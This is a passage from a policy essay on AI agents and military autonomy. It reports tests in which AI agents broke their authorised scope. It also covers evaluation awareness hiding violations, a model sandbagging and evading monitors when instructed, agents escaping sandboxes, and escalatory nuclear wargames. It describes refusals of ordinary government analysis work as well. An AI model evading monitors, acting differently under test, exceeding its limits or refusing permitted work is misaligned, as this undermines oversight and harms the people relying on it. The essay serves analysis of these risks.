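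There is substantial evidence that Astra keeps to its limits. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer, even when testers had made the reviewer easy to evade and Astra could not otherwise finish the task. OpenAI also simulated coding tasks done by its own staff. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 of these tasks, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. Most coding tasks probably give an agent little reason to cross a boundary, so the rate could be much higher when the agent gets stuck.

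OpenAI evidently did not regard the problem as solved. In September 2026, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico also linked the suspended launch to this kind of behaviour. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks before AISI published new results on 1 December. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested. AISI's new results again concerned what the model could break into, so they don't show whether it keeps to a list of targets better than its predecessors.

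### Models that can recognise a test

AISI thinks the main weakness of its September result is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. A model might attack more freely if it infers that the victims are imaginary, which would make 29.2% too high an estimate of what it would do with real targets. Alternatively, it might behave better if it predicts that it will be graded, which would make the estimate too low.

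Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can increase during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model breaks a limit in a share b of the situations it takes to be real, never breaks it when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests. Testers will then measure a violation rate of b(1 − r). If b is 10%, the measured rate changes as follows:

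| Share of tests the model recognises | Violation rate in tests | Violation rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

Evaluation awareness at 20.6% would hide only a fifth of the problem. The trend is more worrying than the level, because the model in the last row would look almost ten times safer than it was, and its makers might take a fall from 9.8% to 1% as proof that their safety training had worked.

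Researchers usually detect this awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The system card for Astra says that OpenAI measures only the awareness that appears there, so it misses any that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors. These results show that Astra can hide things when asked, but not that it would do so on its own. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in the reasoning, and it thinks the ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to simpler tasks.

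OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. This is one employee's suspicion, and by OpenAI's own account it would be difficult to test by measurement.

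An army would have to consider this if a large language model planned its missions. Military trials tend to be easy to recognise because they use prepared ground and dummy targets, and there are no refugees on the road. None of this applies to a ship's gun that fires at fast objects on radar, because its software doesn't reason about who is watching.

### Restraint in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have also played national leaders in simulated wars, which shows how willing they are to use force when nobody has forbidden it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two earlier studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive.

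Payne, at King's College London, ran 21 longer games between Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model led a nuclear-armed state. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, so each had to act on its prediction.

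The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of force or went beyond it:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading for GPT-5.2, because simulated accidents caused both of its all-out wars. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen very severe nuclear options just below all-out war. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate.

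GPT-5.2 is the most useful case for anyone designing tests. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used such weapons every time and won 75% of the games. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have called it restrained, and its opponents made that mistake. Payne notes that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because he built deadlines into particular scenarios, but the model's restraint clearly depended on circumstances.

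Claude never chose all-out war, but this does not establish that it set itself a firm limit, because each model took part only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Even if Claude started an all-out war in 19% of such games on average, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 14.

Claude's announcements were also a poor guide to its actions in a crisis. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once the fighting reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. The game allowed players to bluff their enemies, so this isn't evidence that Claude would lie to its own commander. It is still a reason for commanders to be wary of trusting a system in a crisis just because its reports were accurate in routine work.

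No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to choose, or that they treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation. They may also have been trying to win, since every game ended with a winner and nobody really died. If real systems shared this reluctance, a fight like the one between the two gunboats would be harder to stop, because it ends only when one side holds its fire.

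These games show that a designer can't rely on a model's own caution in situations its rules don't cover. The models used nuclear weapons, but Payne hadn't forbidden this, so the games don't test whether models obey a rule. A clear prohibition might have changed the results a great deal.

### From computer networks to weapons

AISI's 29.2% is not an estimate of how often an armed drone would attack the wrong people, because an agent with internet access can choose from far more actions than a drone with a fixed target profile. The drone can fly, search and fire, but it cannot talk its operator into widening the profile. With such a weapon, recognition errors are a much bigger danger than disobedience. The agents' record is more relevant to systems in which a language model plans the mission, picks the targets or directs other machines, because these would have some of the same freedom to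 look for ways around their limits.

For those systems, the AISI tests show that listing permitted targets in a model's instructions isn't enough to keep it to those targets. A single breach would be enough to show this, even under artificial conditions. But those conditions make it impossible to say how common breaches would be in use. To be 95% confident that a system broke its limit on fewer than one mission in 10,000, an army would need about 30,000 realistic test missions without a breach. Even that many would prove little if the system could recognise the tests.

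The army should also test drones most thoroughly on missions that are going badly. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 became far more violent when it had a deadline. A drone would face similar pressure if it had 10 minutes of battery left, an order to destroy a rocket launcher and no launcher in sight. If every trial included a lawful target, the army would not learn whether a drone that found none would return without firing or attack a lorry instead.

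A separate program between the planner and the weapon, like Arkin's governor, would reduce reliance on the planner's restraint. AISI reports that none of its agents tried to break out of their isolated machines, though they already had an open route to the internet. OpenAI's agents did break out of theirs in July. The separate program therefore has to withstand a planner that may try to get around it, including by feeding it false information about the target. In AISI's most serious case, a person had time to read the malicious code and reject it, but a missile strike can't be undone.

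## Limits set from outside: contracts, military rules and treaties

A separate program can hold an AI planner to a list of targets, but the people who control that program can lengthen the list or switch the program off. An AI company may try to stop them through its contracts, an army may bind itself with internal rules, and states may agree on a treaty. Some of these limits are much easier to change than others, and compliance with some is almost impossible to check.

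### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. This limit was simpler than an "aggressors only" rule because it applied regardless of the target.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the military had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic restrains the ordinary version by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and making users agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards could only record risk scores, not intervene, and Anthropic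 couldn't see the scores. The usage policy was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The ban on autonomous warfare was only a contractual promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see what military users typed. If an officer had broken the promise, the company might have learned of it only from news reports, and could then presumably have sued or ended the contract.

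In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because, in Anthropic's view, the law had not been written with AI in mind. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and he offered to help the department switch suppliers.

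The claim about reliability was Anthropic's judgement of its own product. A company is more believable when it turns down a use of its product than when it advertises one, though Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. The claim was about today's models, so a more reliable model could remove the objection.

The Pentagon's main reply was that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses its product. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

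Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. In March the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

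A company can restrict only its own models, so Anthropic's limit could keep Claude out of an autonomous weapon but couldn't stop the Pentagon from building the weapon with another company's model.

### When restraint looks like a fault

The Pentagon also argued that it couldn't depend on a model that might refuse. The record in the appeal describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. None of these tasks is obviously mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of intercepted calls in which militia members plan to ambush a convoy, and the model refuses because the calls are violent. The convoy's commander then gets no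 warning and drives into the ambush, just as if the model had crashed.

Anthropic couldn't enforce the contract that named the uses it feared. The model's trained refusals needed no outside enforcement, but they also blocked ordinary work. In at least one case, in 2025, the refusals occurred because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

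Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, went further in a memo of 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found nothing in the record to support this. Once the military has installed a model, it doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it.

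Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a company for permission during a battle. Michael's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it.

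Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that Claude was not fully predictable. Anthropic concluded that a person should make the decision to kill, while the Pentagon saw a reason to distrust a supplier that set its own limits. Judge Gregory Katsas raised the point at the appeal hearing in May, saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. But changing supplier doesn't remove the problem. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

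### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The laws use similar words, but the differences decided the cases:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
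| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won on 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts, so it doesn't cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The government's own conduct weakened its case. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

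Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The law covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. They rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the department had acted over a contract term that it considered essential. They wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon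 supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read "manipulate" more broadly than Congress meant. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

The majority's reading matters for any AI system with built-in restraint. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, a developer who adds a safety limit gives the Pentagon possible grounds for excluding its product. Anthropic, a party to the case, argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But the Pentagon still has to determine that each exclusion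 is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would do.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Also on 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade "weapons development" and "battlefield management" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). But according to RedState, Anthropic had allowed weapons development. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's terms for ordinary customers, which were stricter than its military ones.

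The two courts had to decide what the Pentagon may do to a supplier, and neither ruled on whether Claude could reliably choose targets. A ruling for Anthropic would not have restricted any weapon.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reproduces the new text with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

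The 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It says that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. Its other requirements are more specific:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
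- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further instructions.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching it on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.
- If engineers substantially change its algorithms, its targets, its mission or the surroundings it will work in, it needs new approvals.

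Several of these rules would help with problems from earlier cases. A drone that requested instructions when its time ran out would be less likely to attack the nearest lorry as a substitute target. Requiring new approval for each new set of targets would make it harder for an army to quietly switch a weapon from attacking radars to attacking people.

But the exemptions are wide. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior approvals, provided an operator supervises them and they select only "materiel targets" (equipment). Scharre lists aircraft as an example, and an aircraft usually has people in it. A supervised defensive system could therefore skip this review and still make the mistake the Patriot batteries made in 2003. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The directive excludes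 mines and autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover software agents like the ones AISI tested.

The directive is an outside mandate for the company that makes a weapon, but it is closer to self-restraint for the army that uses it, because the same department writes the rules, runs the tests and grants the approvals. One of the three officials who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, the position Michael held when he negotiated with Anthropic.

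The department can also rewrite the directive, as it did in 2023, so anyone who relies on it has to check which version is in force. The 2012 version said that testing should "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and the 2023 version replaced this with "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more accurate, since no test can guarantee performance, but Scharre calls it a softer requirement. The new version was stricter in other ways, such as adding the limit on area.

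### What a legal review can test

International law requires many states to examine new weapons before they use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) explains that the state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

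Suppose an army submits for review a drone that fires at anyone who points a rifle at a convoy. Reviewers can examine the target profile and the training data. They can order trials in which actors carry rifles, shovels and camera tripods, and count how often the drone targets the wrong person. They can also test whether it stops when someone raises his hands, and whether it stays inside its area if it loses its satellite signal. If the trials go badly, they can reject the drone or approve it only for places without civilians.

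They can't know in advance who will be on the road when the drone is used, or whether the military value of a particular shot will justify the danger to a passing bus. They are also unlikely to ask whether a convoy belongs to an invader, because the answer depends on the war rather than the drone.

Approval of a weapon for one place is little evidence that it is suitable for another, so a commander who takes a weapon approved for empty desert into a town is not protected by that approval. Reviewers who approve one version of a self-learning system may also know little about how a later one behaves because, as Gaeta notes, neither the programmer nor the user can fully predict how such a system will perform its task.

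Each state reviews its own weapons, so a government that wants a drone quickly can choose the reviewers. The duty to review is still useful where officials take it seriously, because someone has to write down what the weapon is for before anyone depends on it.

### The Geneva talks

A treaty could bind armies in a way their own directives can't. Before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the result. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

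Russia's delegate had said in September that his country saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. According to Scharre, the American position at the UN has long centred on the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". That standard leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. Campaigners say that both countries mainly want to develop the weapons without restriction. That may be true, but there is also a reasonable case for their caution. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and Wood's example of the drone in the headquarters shows how a general ban could rule out the less harmful weapon. A government may also fear that its enemies would cheat while it kept the treaty.

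The conference gave an expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", as Anews reported, and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

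Those states could negotiate without the others, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did. Most of the world's countries have joined the mine ban treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could be strict but leave out several of the countries most likely to build them.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

If a machine kills the wrong person, lawyers have to decide whose act it was. Gaeta argues that when a war crime involves a prohibited attack, the person who used the weapon always carried out the attack, even if the system failed and struck something he didn't intend. On this view, if a patrol leader launches a drone against men with rocket launchers and it kills a surveyor instead, the patrol leader has attacked the surveyor.

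That doesn't make the patrol leader guilty of a war crime, which usually also requires a guilty state of mind. Some lawyers doubt that a user can have one if he couldn't foresee what the system would do. A prosecutor would have a much better case if engineers had told the patrol leader that the software often mistook tripods for launchers, and he had sent the drone to a building site anyway.

Programmers are even harder to prosecute. They normally work in peacetime, and a war crime has to be connected to an armed conflict, so Gaeta thinks in principle they can't be responsible for one when a system fails. She notes that another scholar, Marta Bo, disagrees. Bo argues that programmers partly decide how a weapon will behave after activation, so they keep some control over it and could be responsible if they could foresee the crime. Gaeta mentions that another possible route is to treat the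 duty to review new weapons as binding on the individuals involved as well as the state, but she says scholars would have to explore this further.

The machine may also work perfectly but apply a wrong definition. Suppose an officer defines an aggressor as any adult who carries a long object within 500 metres of a convoy, and the drone kills a farmer carrying a hoe. Nobody can blame a malfunction, and the officer would struggle to claim that he hadn't foreseen the result, because farmers commonly carry long tools. A machine that reliably applies a written definition can therefore make responsibility clearer, provided the army records who approved the wording.

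Gaeta also thinks the state is unquestionably responsible for what its forces' weapons do, including strikes nobody intended. She warns that if lawyers accepted the opposite, it would become almost impossible to establish that a state had broken the law of armed conflict. This is an argument against the government in Leys's scenario that denies a weapon's act was its own. The injured state would still have to show that the strike broke an international obligation, but it wouldn't have to find the person who gave the order.

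State responsibility matters most when every copy of a weapon's software has the same flaw. A hundred patrol leaders might each launch a drone on the same morning with no reason to suspect the flaw. Prosecutors might be unable to convict any of them, but the state could still owe compensation for all the deaths the drones caused.

### A mandate depends on who holds it

In the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than the company did. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Under that policy, a company that wants stricter limits than the law sets has to give them up or lose the business.

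The argument for government control is still serious. Voters can remove a president but not the directors of an AI company, and a supplier that refuses to work on autonomous weapons might later refuse to work on missile defence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says that a company may decline the government's business, but that it creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Amodei himself accepted that the government makes military decisions.

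But the argument depends on the law containing the necessary limits. "All lawful uses" permits everything the law doesn't forbid, and no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict also treats both sides alike, so an invading army could comply with a contract for all lawful uses throughout its invasion. Such a contract therefore can't restrict a weapon to fighting aggressors.

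Verification is weak at every level. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, and outsiders can't see most of what happens in a weapons review. Treaty inspectors would have a harder job than inspectors who count missiles, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a software setting, which an operator could change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could ask for the drone's records after a suspicious strike, but those would also reveal how its sensors and tactics work, so few armies would hand them over willingly. Anews reported that procedural disagreements at the November conference prevented states from even reviewing how members had carried out the existing convention.

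A treaty's definition of what it bans affects how much inspectors could prove. If it banned autonomous weapons that target people, inspectors who could show that an autonomous drone had selected and killed a man walking alone across a field would have strong evidence of a breach. If it allowed attacks on aggressors, the government that sent the drone could claim that he was an aggressor.
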